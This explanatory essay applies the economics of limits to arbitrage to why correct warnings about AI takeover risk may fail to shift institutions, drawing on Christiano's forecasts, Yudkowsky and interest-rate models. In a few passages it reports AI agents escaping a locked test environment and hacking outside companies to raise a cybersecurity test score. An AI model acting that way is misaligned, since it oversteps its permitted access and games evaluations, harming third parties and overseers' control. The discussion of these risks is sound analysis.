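# Why correct warnings about AI risk can fail to shift institutional beliefs

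## What are the limits to arbitrage, and why apply them to warnings about AI?

The limits to arbitrage are the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price. Financial economists developed the idea, mostly in the 1990s, to explain why some assets trade for months or years at prices that specialists know are wrong, even though the specialists could profit from the error. Something similar may happen to warnings about AI. People who study AI closely sometimes put a risk far higher than the budgets and rules of companies and governments imply, yet those institutions carry on much as before.

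Paul Christiano gave a warning of this kind in Toronto on 9 November 2026, on the first evening of the Hinton Lectures, a public series that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton hosts. The journalist Paul Wells, in *Driverless* (2026), quotes him as saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. A week later, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

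Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center. He once led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and was later head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI is one of the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, along with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When he joined, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He was therefore warning about a company whose board he sat on, although he gave the interview as a private citizen.

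Plenty of informed people reject such warnings. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the year's incidents of AI agents breaking into other systems came from poor oversight and badly designed test environments. The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted forecasts of AI doom since 2018 and repeated his doubts at length two weeks after the lecture, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI already does harm and carries real risks, but thinks talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's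 *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet and object to treating it as a potential superintelligence. The dispute is over how soon transformative AI will come and whether people will keep control of it. Transformative AI means AI that changes living standards or human survival at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

Even people who take the prospect seriously disagree. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI progress would feed on itself and produce systems more competent than any human expert. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50%. According to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), Christiano conceded that few people share his view that laboratories should stop improving their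 training algorithms until their security is better.

Suppose the evidence available in November 2026 did support Christiano's figures. The warning would then count as correct here even if no takeover ever happened, since a 10% risk usually doesn't materialize. A common argument holds that a correct warning would spread, because laboratories, governments and investors have every reason to find out about a danger of that size. Since they have not changed course, the argument concludes, the danger is probably overstated. This inference is worth taking seriously, and it has the same form as the argument that a share must be worth roughly its price because otherwise somebody would already have traded on the difference. Economists have studied the share argument for decades and know a good deal about when it fails. Their theory is the place to start, though it needs some adapting because warnings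 have no market price.

### The case that prices are right

Arbitrage is buying what is underpriced and selling what is overpriced. In the textbook version, a trader does both at once, using the same asset or two nearly identical ones in markets with different prices. The sale pays for the purchase, so the trade needs no money. Later gains on one side cancel losses on the other, so there is no risk, and the trader keeps the price difference. Economists care about arbitrage because it closes the price gap, as buying raises the lower price and selling reduces the higher one.

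The efficient market hypothesis builds on this, holding that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can consistently beat the market except by taking more risk. Emmons and Schmid (2002), in *Asset Mispricing, Arbitrage, and Volatility*, reduce the academic case for it to two rhetorical questions: Why would profit-seeking traders leave a profitable opportunity alone? And if none remain, how could anyone predict prices well enough to profit?

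Under the efficient market hypothesis, prices will be right even if most traders are ignorant or follow fashion, provided that a few others know better and can trade on what they know without limit. The hypothesis depends heavily on that condition. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that traders who pushed prices away from their proper values would have to buy high and sell low, and so would lose money on average. He argued that it is implausible that arbitrageurs as a group do that.

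### A sure profit that loses money first

Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, challenge the proviso with a simple trade. Two futures contracts each promise delivery of German government bonds with a face value of DM250,000 on the same date. One trades in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. If the contracts are identical (in reality the trading hours and delivery terms differed a little), an arbitrageur can buy in London and sell in Frankfurt, and the two positions must cancel out on the delivery date.

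The textbook is wrong on one point, because the arbitrageur has to put up money and does not receive the DM5,000 difference up front. Each exchange requires a security deposit, DM3,000 in London and DM3,500 in Frankfurt, for a total of DM6,500. If both prices soon move to DM242,500, each exchange pays out DM2,500 and returns its deposit, and the arbitrageur has made DM5,000.

But suppose that the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000 while London stays where it was, although nothing about the bonds has changed. Anyone starting the trade now would lock in a larger profit of DM10,000, but the arbitrageur who started earlier must immediately pay the Frankfurt exchange DM5,000 to cover the loss so far. That arbitrageur is still certain to make the original profit if they can always find more cash. Otherwise, they will have to close the position at a loss by buying in Frankfurt and selling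 in London, which pushes the two prices further apart.

Shleifer and Vishny argue that finding out which prices are wrong takes specialised work, and that the few people who do it bet mainly with money that belongs to banks, endowments and rich individuals. In their phrase, "brains and resources are separated". They find a different picture implicit in Eugene Fama's classic 1965 analysis of efficient markets, where a huge number of tiny arbitrageurs each bet so little on any one mispricing that cash never runs short. They object that the millions of small traders generally don't know which prices are wrong.

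### The model, step by step

Shleifer and Vishny turn this separation into a small model. It has one asset, three dates and three kinds of participant.

The asset is worth V. Noise traders, who trade on mood or on a mistake, undervalue it by S1 at date 1 and S2 at date 2. Arbitrageurs know V. They manage funds of F1 at date 1 and F2 at date 2, and at date 1 they put D1 into the asset and hold any remainder in cash. The funds belong to investors, who do not know V, cannot understand the trading strategy, and judge an arbitrageur only by past returns. At date 3 everybody learns V and the price equals it. This last assumption favors the arbitrageurs, because they are certain to be proved right on a known date. Any trouble they face must therefore arise before date 3.

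There is one unit of the asset for sale, so its price equals all the money that people spend on it. Noise traders spend V − S1 at date 1 and arbitrageurs add D1. At date 2, if the mistake has not gone away, noise traders spend V − S2, and arbitrageurs put in everything they have left, because the price is now sure to rise to V. Hence:

p1 = V − S1 + D1

p2 = V − S2 + F2

The remaining equation says how much the arbitrageurs have left:

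F2 = F1 − a × D1 × (1 − p2/p1)

The term in brackets is the fractional fall in price between the two dates, and multiplying it by D1 gives the money lost. The number a measures how strongly investors respond to losses. If a = 1, the fund shrinks by exactly what it lost. If a is greater than 1, investors also withdraw some of what is left. When the price rises, the fund gains by the same formula and new money comes in. Shleifer and Vishny call this performance-based arbitrage. More generally, performance-based funding is support that a backer gives or withdraws according to recent results, regardless of how good the opportunity now looks.

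The second and third equations depend on each other. A lower price means a bigger loss, a bigger loss means less money in the fund, and less money in the fund means a lower price. One has to solve them together. With all the money invested at date 1, so that D1 = F1, the solution is:

p2 = (V − S2 + F1 − a × F1) / (1 − a × F1/p1)

In Shleifer and Vishny's example, an asset is worth V = 1, and noise traders undervalue it by S1 = 0.3 at date 1 and S2 = 0.4 at date 2. Arbitrageurs start with funds of F1 = 0.2, and the sensitivity of their funding to past returns is a = 1.2. The price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90 at date 1 and 0.56 / 0.733 = 0.764 at date 2, when the arbitrageurs' funds have fallen to 0.164. The table compares these results with what the same formulas give under other assumptions about the investors.

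| Assumption | Price at date 1 | Funds at date 2 | Price at date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitrageurs at all | 0.70 | none | 0.60 |
| Arbitrageurs can replace all lost funds | 0.90 | 0.200 | 0.80 |
| Losses stay lost, no withdrawals (a = 1) | 0.90 | 0.171 | 0.771 |
| Investors withdraw after losses (a = 1.2) | 0.90 | 0.164 | 0.764 |
| Investors withdraw heavily (a = 3) | 0.90 | none | 0.60 |

The arbitrageurs were right at date 1 that the asset was underpriced, and at date 2 it is even more underpriced. Buying at the date 1 price of 0.90 and holding until date 3 earns 11%, while buying at the date 2 price of 0.764 earns 31%. Yet the arbitrageurs have 18% less money to invest at date 2, and they cut their holdings from 22.2% of the asset to 21.4%, even though they know it is worth far more than its price. Shleifer and Vishny prove that arbitrageurs sell at date 2 whenever they start fully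 invested, the mistake deepens and a is above 1.

The price would have been 0.80 if somebody had replaced the fund's losses. Most of the drop from there to 0.764 happens because nobody does, and withdrawals account for less than 0.01 of it. Withdrawals become destructive only when investors are quicker to withdraw after losses. At a = 3, the fund is empty by date 2, and the price is the same as if no informed trader had ever entered the market.

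When noise traders grow more pessimistic, the price falls by more than their pessimism has grown. If arbitrageurs could replace lost funds, each extra 0.01 of pessimism would lower the price at date 2 by 0.01. In the worked example, it lowers the price by nearly 0.014 because the fall also shrinks the arbitrageurs' fund. If pessimism at date 2 reaches 0.5 instead of 0.4, the price drops to 0.627 and the arbitrageurs have only 0.127 left. In earlier theories, informed traders bet most aggressively when prices were furthest from the truth, but in this model they have the least money to bet with at that point.

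Sensible arbitrageurs sometimes keep money in reserve in case the mistake deepens. In the example, they invest everything at date 1 if the chance of that is below about 35%, since the likely quick profit outweighs the danger. If the chance is 50%, they invest 0.174 and hold back the rest. The price at date 2 is then slightly better, at 0.777. But the price at date 1 is worse, at 0.874 instead of 0.90, because the fear of running out of money later weakens the correction.

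### Why the investors are not fools

Shleifer and Vishny assume that both the arbitrageurs and their investors are fully rational, so the model doesn't depend on clients panicking. Given what investors can see, it is reasonable for them to withdraw money from a manager whose prospects have just improved.

The investor sees a loss, which might have come from bad luck, from a worsening of the mispricing the manager is betting against, or from the manager's incompetence. The more managers differ in ability, the more reason the investor has to blame incompetence. If everyone knew that all managers were equally good, a loss would be a reason to invest more, because it would mean that the bargain had grown. When ability varies widely and nobody can observe it directly, a loss is evidence of a bad manager, and an investor who moves the money elsewhere is drawing the right conclusion from poor information.

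Explaining a strategy to investors has limited value. Arbitrageurs keep their methods secret so that others cannot copy them, and an investor who heard the whole strategy would have trouble judging whether it was sound. A bad manager can claim, just as a good one would, that market prices are wrong, that the error has grown, and that investors should therefore put in more money.

Shleifer and Vishny also doubt that good managers could set themselves apart from pretenders by offering to work for less than cost in return for a share of the eventual gain. A manager with limited means cannot insure clients against large losses. Pretenders would accept the same terms, because they would sometimes win by luck and their time is worth less elsewhere. And a manager who has just lost a lot of money may no longer be sure of being right.

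That last point goes beyond the formal model. An honest arbitrageur may also decide after a run of losses that the strategy was mistaken, and give it up. Others sell before they have to because they fear that one more bad month will set off a rush of withdrawals. Inside a firm, a boss who is unsure of a subordinate may order the position closed before the outcome is known. These problems affect established funds less than new ones, because investors learn less from a single loss when a fund has a long record. Established funds therefore still have money to invest when prices are furthest out of line and returns are highest.

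### Which mistakes last

Shleifer and Vishny use this to predict where wrong prices will last. Informed traders favor markets where they can work out the true value with some confidence and collect the profit soon. These include bonds, whose future payments are almost certain, and currencies that a central bank is holding at an artificial rate, where the error is plain and may correct quickly. Shares meet these conditions poorly. Mispricing should last where prices swing widely before reaching the true value, where the truth is slow to come out, and where few people understand the reasoning.

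The main illustration is the tendency of unfashionable "value" shares, which are cheap relative to the company's earnings or assets, to do better in the long run than fashionable ones. Buying value shares was very likely to beat the American market over five years, but the odds were only about 60% over a single year. A manager whose clients review results every year could therefore follow a sound strategy and still look incompetent about four years in ten. Something like the model's full sequence happened to American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Prices fell sharply, value investors bought heavily, prices kept falling, clients left, and the investors had to sell. Bank shares then did very well, but many of the funds that had been right about them had already sold.

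Research on mutual funds gives broader evidence that withdrawals move prices. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010), a survey of the theory, describes work by Joshua Coval and Erik Stafford on shares that funds sold because their clients were withdrawing money. Over the quarter of the sales and the one before, the shares most exposed to these forced sales lost 7.9% relative to expected returns. They regained 6.1% in the following year and 9.7% within eighteen months. Sales that had little to do with the companies, together with a shortage of buyers able to step in, would explain such a predictable recovery, whereas news about the companies would not.

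In any of these cases, a skeptic can still object that nobody knows what the shares were worth. Economists therefore often cite a case where arithmetic answers that objection. On 2 March 2000, the American technology company 3Com sold a small part of Palm, its handheld computer subsidiary, to the public. It announced that it would distribute the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, giving them 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share they held. Each 3Com share therefore carried a right to 1.525 Palm shares plus a claim on everything else 3Com owned. Because that claim could not be worth less than zero, a 3Com share was worth at least as much as 1.525 Palm shares.

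Palm closed that day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145. It closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. The two prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $22 billion. People were paying $95 for Palm shares they could have got for much less by buying the parent company, and Gromb and Vayanos report that the mispricing lasted about two months.

This shows that an obvious error can survive in one of the most closely watched markets in the world. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism in Shleifer and Vishny's model. The mistake was easy to understand and had an expected end date, so by their account it should have been short-lived, and it was, compared with the mispricing of value shares. The obstacle was probably the difficulty of selling Palm short, which means borrowing the shares, selling them and buying them back later. Few of Palm's shares were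 in public hands, so there were few to borrow, and a trader who knew the price was too high might have had no way to bet against it. Gromb and Vayanos list the cost of short selling as one of four burdens on arbitrageurs, along with risk, restrictions on borrowing money, and the shortage of investors' capital that Shleifer and Vishny describe.

### How serious are the limits?

Defenders of efficient markets say that the high returns behind most of the supposed mistakes are a fair reward for risk. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French argued in 1992 that value shares earn more because they share an exposure to some kind of economic distress, which investors rightly dislike. On this view the price was right, and the economist who called it wrong was using a poor measure of risk. Shleifer and Vishny reply that Fama and French did not precisely identify the economic factor behind this distress, and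 that the pattern fits just as well with investors who expect fast-growing companies to keep growing fast. The risk argument cannot explain the 3Com case, but few pairs of assets have such similar payoffs, so mispricing can seldom be proved this way.

Other objections are that withdrawals may not matter much even when prices go wrong. Clients take time to leave. Arbitrageurs hold several positions, which rarely all lose at once. Some funds restrict withdrawals for a year or more, and some traders have their own money and can buy when everyone else is selling. Shleifer and Vishny accept these points for moderate price movements. In extreme ones, they point out, lenders demand repayment faster than clients do, most specialists have already committed their money, and outsiders with spare cash lack the knowledge and reputation to take over. Their case is strongest for rare, large pricing errors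 and fairly weak for ordinary ones.

Emmons and Schmid offer the most useful correction, a version of the model with more realistic contracts. Their arbitrageur earns fees like a hedge fund manager's, reinvests them in the fund, and never withdraws that stake. Clients can withdraw only their own money. Under these terms, the arbitrageur reduces mispricing no matter how sensitive clients are to past losses. During a crisis, the arbitrageur limits both mispricing and price swings, even when short of money. In the original example, too, the price of 0.764 is worse than 0.80 but much better than the 0.60 that would hold without informed traders. The theory therefore doesn't support the idea that informed people have no effect.

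Shleifer and Vishny do not claim that markets in general become less accurate as investors grow more sensitive to results. If a mispricing corrects gradually, arbitrageurs profit from the first partial correction, the profit attracts more money, and that money speeds up the rest of the correction. Investors who withdraw money from a correct bet while it is losing will add money once it starts to win, so much depends on whether there is any early confirmation.

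These replies leave one difficulty unaddressed. Inside the model, V is a known number, so we can easily say that the arbitrageur is right and the clients are making a reasonable but costly mistake. Outside it, a trader who has lost money and insists that the market will eventually agree may be right, like the arbitrageur in the example, or may just be wrong, and the investor's problem is that the two look alike. The theory explains how a correct judgement can fail to move a price, but that failure is not evidence that the judgement is correct.

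## What corresponds to price, capital and profit when the claim is a warning?

A trader who thinks a share is underpriced can buy it, but someone who thinks a company underestimates a danger can only try to persuade the company. To try, they usually need a salary, a grant or an invitation from someone else. This dependence makes Shleifer and Vishny's model seem relevant to warnings. The table matches the model's terms with their counterparts for warnings.

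| In the market | For a warning |
|---|---|
| Price | Institutional belief: the estimate of a risk that an organization's budgets, rules and decisions imply |
| True value | The probability that the available evidence supports |
| Arbitrageur | Warner: a person or body that puts a risk higher than the institution does |
| Investors in the fund | Sponsors: whoever gives the warner money, a job, access or a hearing |
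| Capital | Money, staff time, access to decision-makers, and credibility |
| A loss while the bet is open | Time passing without any sign of the danger |
| The date when everyone learns the value | Resolution: the moment when events or a check settle the claim in a way both sides accept |
| Profit | Being shown right, which brings credibility and, through it, more of everything else |

Suppose an institute warns that AI agents will soon be able to break into company networks, and two years pass without a serious case. The foundation that funds the institute can't judge the technical argument, but it can see that the prediction has not come true, so it moves its money to another cause. The institute then has fewer people to make its case, even if the evidence has grown stronger.

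The analogy is weakest for capital. A fund can move its money from one asset to another in seconds, but someone giving a warning can't easily turn a grant into a minister's attention, or a good reputation among researchers into credibility with investors.

### Working out what an institution believes

Anyone can look up a share price. To learn what an institution believes about a risk, an outsider has to work backwards from its decisions, because its members may say one thing and budget for another. An organization that weighs costs against benefits will take a precaution when

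p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance of the disaster, r is the share of that chance the precaution would remove, L is the loss the organization itself would suffer, and C is the cost of the precaution.

A company might refuse to spend $20 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk of a $1 billion accident. If the company would bear the whole loss, its refusal implies that it puts the chance of an accident below 4%. If it would bear only $200 million and the public would bear the rest, the same refusal is consistent with any estimate up to 20%. If it would bear the whole loss but its rivals could cause the same disaster, its own safeguard might remove only a twentieth of the danger, and its refusal would then be consistent with any estimate up to 40%.

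So inaction alone is weak evidence of disbelief. The institutional belief is the value of p that best fits an organization's decisions, after allowing for the losses it wouldn't bear and the dangers it can't reduce by itself.

### What makes a warning correct

A warning is correct if the evidence at the time supported the probability the warner gave, whatever happens afterwards. Someone who predicts a plane crash because of a dream has not given a correct warning, even if the plane crashes.

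No AI catastrophe has happened, so events haven't yet confirmed the warnings of one, but its absence so far doesn't refute them either. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If an observer initially thinks each is equally likely to be right, a year without a takeover should lower the probability that the first is right only from 50% to about 48%. If a takeover did happen, there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts.

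Narrower claims about how fast AI will progress and what AI systems will do are a fairer test because events settle them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several disclosures from that year. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

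Anyone who predicted whether AI systems could do such things has now been shown right or wrong. The results don't settle the larger dispute. LeCun accepts that the break-ins happened but blames careless oversight, and someone who correctly warned of break-ins could still be wrong about takeover. A good record on the narrow claims is a reason to take the larger one seriously, and probably the best reason an outsider can have before the event.

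### When should a society have corrected its own mistakes?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, applied the economics of efficient markets to society at large in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Before 2015, almost nobody was working on how to make very capable AI systems safe. He asked whether he should have concluded from this that there was no useful work to do, since academics would otherwise have been doing it.

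His answer depends on distinguishing efficiency, inexploitability and adequacy. A price is efficient relative to an observer who can't predict which way it will move on average. A market is inexploitable if nobody can profit from its errors, even if some people can see them. In his example, 20,000 optimists compete for 10,000 houses. Skeptics who expect a crash can decline to buy, but they can't sell houses short, so the price stays too high. A society is adequate in some respect if it has already taken the cheap and well-known opportunities to get something people want, such as lives saved per dollar.

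A society can be inexploitable without being adequate. Yudkowsky imagines a field where researchers compete hard for citations and funders compete hard for prestige. A project that would save many lives but earn neither doesn't happen. A single public-spirited researcher can't find a funder for it, nor can a single public-spirited funder find a researcher.

Institutions' failure to act on AI risk is much weaker evidence about the danger than a share price is about a company. Traders compete fiercely to price shares correctly because they are paid for it, but few officials or executives earn more by estimating AI risk accurately. This weakens the argument that a real AI danger would already have changed what institutions do, because that argument assumes institutions respond adequately to risk.

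The main criticism of the book is about what an individual should do with this conclusion. Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, admires the account of how institutions fail but is disappointed by the later attack on the "outside view", which means asking how often people in one's own position turn out to be right. Alexander's father used to come home from time-share presentations convinced he had found a bargain, and the family would remind him that everyone who bought a time-share regretted it. He still found the sales talk persuasive, but he didn't buy. Yudkowsky says he would take such modesty more seriously if he saw modest people achieving great things. Alexander replies that its purpose is to avoid stupid mistakes, and that nobody notices the mistakes it prevents. An official who receives a dozen alarming and well-argued memos a month is in much the same position as the father.

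Later evidence has also weakened one of the book's leading examples. Yudkowsky had sided with economists who thought that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars. He wrote that when the bank began creating more in 2013, real economic output grew by 2.3% after a falling trend. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling, except during the global recession, and that the trend didn't visibly change. Hausman and Wieland (2015) had found that the new policy weakened the yen and raised share prices but had muted effects outside financial markets. Barnett doesn't say the bank was wrong to create more money, and the argument about incentives doesn't depend on this case. But Yudkowsky had presented it as a test that he had passed, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson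 accepted it as one in his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Both treated the claim as resolved long before Barnett checked the figures.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The prices of the two German bond contracts in Shleifer and Vishny's example had to match on the delivery date. An institution has no such date by which it must revise a belief. It can keep a mistaken estimate for decades, and when an event seems to contradict that estimate, it can often explain the event away. A warner therefore can't work out how long their money has to last.

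An arbitrageur who can hold on until the price corrects keeps the gain. When a warning prevents a disaster, the benefit goes to everyone who would have suffered, and the warner can't charge them for it. Being right also doesn't increase a warner's influence the way it increases an investor's. Alexander points out that investors rush to give money to a stock-picker with Warren Buffett's record, which gives that person's judgment more weight in the market. He then imagines a law that caps every investment at $1,000. The few people who understood a company could no longer move its price by themselves. They could try advising others, but frauds would offer advice too, and few buyers could tell them apart. Warners work under similar limits, since they can gather attention rather than capital, and false warnings also attract attention.

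An arbitrageur gets rich when other traders come round to their view, because the price rises. When a warner persuades an institution to take precautions, the disaster may not happen, and the warner then looks like an alarmist. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls this the prophet's paradox. *The Prophet’s Paradox* (Tabarrok, 2025) describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer as an exaggeration because the predicted harm never came. It never came partly because of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the chemicals responsible. Tabarrok is mainly interested in the effect on politicians. Voters reward them for handling emergencies but give them little credit for preventing any, so they prepare to cope with disasters instead of avoiding them.

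In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, law professor Levmore (2026) gives the example of a teacher who tells a student to expect to fail an exam. The student gets scared, studies and passes. The teacher's forecast was right when it was made, but it now looks wrong, and the next student may ignore a similar one. Levmore concludes that one can properly test a forecaster only on predictions that people ignored or never heard, or on events that no reaction could have changed. Even then, the test needs many trials and some assurance that the forecaster told every audience the same thing. For AI, this means that if companies act on one forecaster's warnings and ignore those of an equally good one, the first may end up with a worse-looking record.

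One partial remedy is for the teacher to make a two-step prediction that the student will fail without more study and pass with it. Levmore notes that such predictions are hard to disprove, which protects bad forecasters as well as good ones. Another is to compare places that responded differently. If one city hires more police and its neighbor doesn't, the difference in crime gives some idea of whether the warning was sound. That could work for AI accidents at individual companies, but not for a worldwide catastrophe, because there is no other world without the precautions to compare with ours.

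Levmore also doubts that the paradox generally leads to too little caution. Leaders have a reason to prepare, because they may lose office if they ignore a warning and the disaster happens. People sometimes thank a forecaster whose prediction failed. A government that arms against a feared attack may provoke its enemy into arming too, which makes the fear look wise and encourages overspending. The paradox can't explain much of the present resistance to AI warnings, because it applies only to warnings that people have acted on.

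The last difference is in how opinions add up. In the model, traders move the price in proportion to the money they spend, so even a shrunken fund has some effect. Organizations don't average their members' views like that. If one person decides, everyone else's conviction may have no effect until that person is convinced, and if several people hold a veto, one doubter can block action. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support work on ways of slowing AI development. Together they had far less power to slow it than the few people who run the companies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories then endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September. Unlike the model's price, an institution's position can stay fixed for years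 and then jump.

The same point suggests a simpler explanation for many failures. Aaronson writes that in about two-thirds of his own battles with bureaucracies, one person could have solved the problem without losing anything and chose not to. His main complaint about Yudkowsky's book is that it doesn't address how often its elaborate mechanisms are needed. His estimate reflects only one person's experience, but the same question applies to a theory borrowed from finance.

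### Other reasons an institution might not move

Lack of support for warners is only one possible reason for inaction. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky traces society's failures to three causes: some people would gain little or lose out by acting, some can't get reliable information, and some systems can't be improved by anyone acting alone. Each could explain why a correct warning about AI changes nothing, though inaction could also mean that the warning is wrong.

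Frontier laboratories favor the explanation that they can't act alone. The signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in June that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on whatever the others do. In the formula above, r is small and C is large, while p may be high. A company in this position should support binding rules that cover its rivals and help pay for inspections to enforce them. It should also take the precautions that work whatever its rivals do, such as closely monitoring its own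 agents.

If belief follows interest, a company will find reasons to oppose a binding rule even when the rule covers everybody. Its staff's estimates of the risk should also rise when they leave or sell their shares, even without new evidence about AI. Public warnings don't rule this explanation out, because a warning can serve an interest too. Outlook Business quotes Gary Marcus as saying that Anthropic didn't really want a pause and was playing to investors before its stock market listing. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, mocked the company for likening AI to nuclear weapons and racing ahead anyway. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would put off its listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because putting off a listing can be expensive, but a company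 may have several reasons for doing it.

Sometimes a warning never reaches the people who could act on it. In Yudkowsky's example, American hospitals spent years giving babies with damaged digestive systems an intravenous formula with the wrong fats, while a few specialists knew of a better one. He argues that so many people are demanding attention for so many causes that listeners can't pick out the honest ones, just as a used-car buyer can't tell an honest dealer from a crook. A researcher could test this explanation by asking decision-makers to restate the warning and the probability attached to it. A better test would be to brief a randomly chosen half of a group of legislators and see whether they vote differently from the rest.

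If the warning is wrong, well-informed people with nothing at stake should remain unconvinced after hearing the full case. The doubters should also have been more accurate than the warners on claims that events have already settled. An institution that ignored the warning would then have been right to do so, whatever its motives.

The explanation borrowed from finance predicts that warners will lose money, staff and access after quiet periods in which the evidence has held up or grown stronger, and that institutions will then pay them less attention. Warners whose sponsors can't withdraw support should keep their influence longer. If warners are well funded and decision-makers listen to them, but nothing changes, the failure must have another cause.

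### The extinction statement of May 2023

The leaders of the frontier laboratories are a test case because they have put a belief in writing. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did, according to the organizers' post, *Statement on AI Extinction*. Their preamble, in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, says they wanted to make such fears easier to voice and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them.

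All three companies kept building more capable systems. Three years later, OpenAI was testing a research model more powerful than anything it had released. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, it was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face.

In this case the leaders who signed had certainly heard the warning. It is less clear from their signatures how strongly they believed it. The sentence they signed contained no probability, deadline or promise, so a person who put the risk at 1% and a person who put it at 50% could both sign. It also called the risk a global priority without making anyone in particular responsible for the work. Signing required very little, and a leader might have done it while feeling trapped by competition or while preferring not to think about what the belief required.

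There is some evidence for the trap. Hassabis declined to sign an earlier letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and later explained that only the signatories would have stopped. The laboratories' support for joint limits in 2026 also fits companies that believed in the danger but couldn't afford to slow down alone. Still, Huamani and Chan observe that in theory any of them could have slowed down at any time, and one of them briefly did. Axios reports Altman as saying that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training its own models, so rivals evidently didn't make every pause impossible. But a pause after an embarrassing accident costs a company far less than one that lasts for years, and this one doesn't show that OpenAI could have afforded a longer one.

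Either way, the limits to arbitrage explain little about these three men. They had signed the warning themselves, so nobody had to keep a warner funded until they accepted it. The theory explains more about legislators, voters and, above all, investors, who decide how much money and freedom the laboratories get and who never signed such a warning.

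## Do financial markets price AI risk, and can an informed investor correct them?

An investor who thinks the market underrates AI can literally arbitrage the difference by trading on that view. If they are right and can hold the position long enough, they should make money and move prices closer to their correct level. Economists studying what investors expect from AI have mostly looked at government bonds, because the interest rate on a safe thirty-year bond depends on what people expect from the next thirty years in general, whereas a share price depends heavily on one company's prospects.

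### Why a boom and an extinction should both raise interest rates

In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. They started from the Ramsey rule, a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the return on lending after inflation:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate over some period and g is the rate at which people expect their consumption to grow. ρ (rho) measures how much they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. σ (sigma) measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time.

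People save less and borrow more if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, because an extra dollar will matter less to them. They do the same if they expect to be dead by then, because they would have no use for the savings. Either expectation pushes interest rates up until enough people are willing to lend. A boom raises g, the growth rate of consumption, and a risk of extinction raises ρ, the rate at which people discount the future.

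With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Expected growth of 30% a year, a common benchmark for what AI might bring if it stayed under human control, gives a real rate of 31%. No real rate in the data was above 5%.

Chow and colleagues also modeled the case where the arrival of transformative AI is uncertain. In their baseline, the chance that it arrives is 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year until 2036 and 4% a year until 2052. The economy grows by 1.8% a year until the AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that it kills everyone and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. The table gives the thirty-year real interest rate the model implies for this baseline and for other timelines.

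| Chance of transformative AI | Modeled 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| 10% by 2043 | 3.3% |
| 20% by 2043 | 3.9% |
| 45% by 2043 (the baseline) | 5.9% |
| 50% by 2032 | 9.3% |
| 50% by 2027 | 15.8% |

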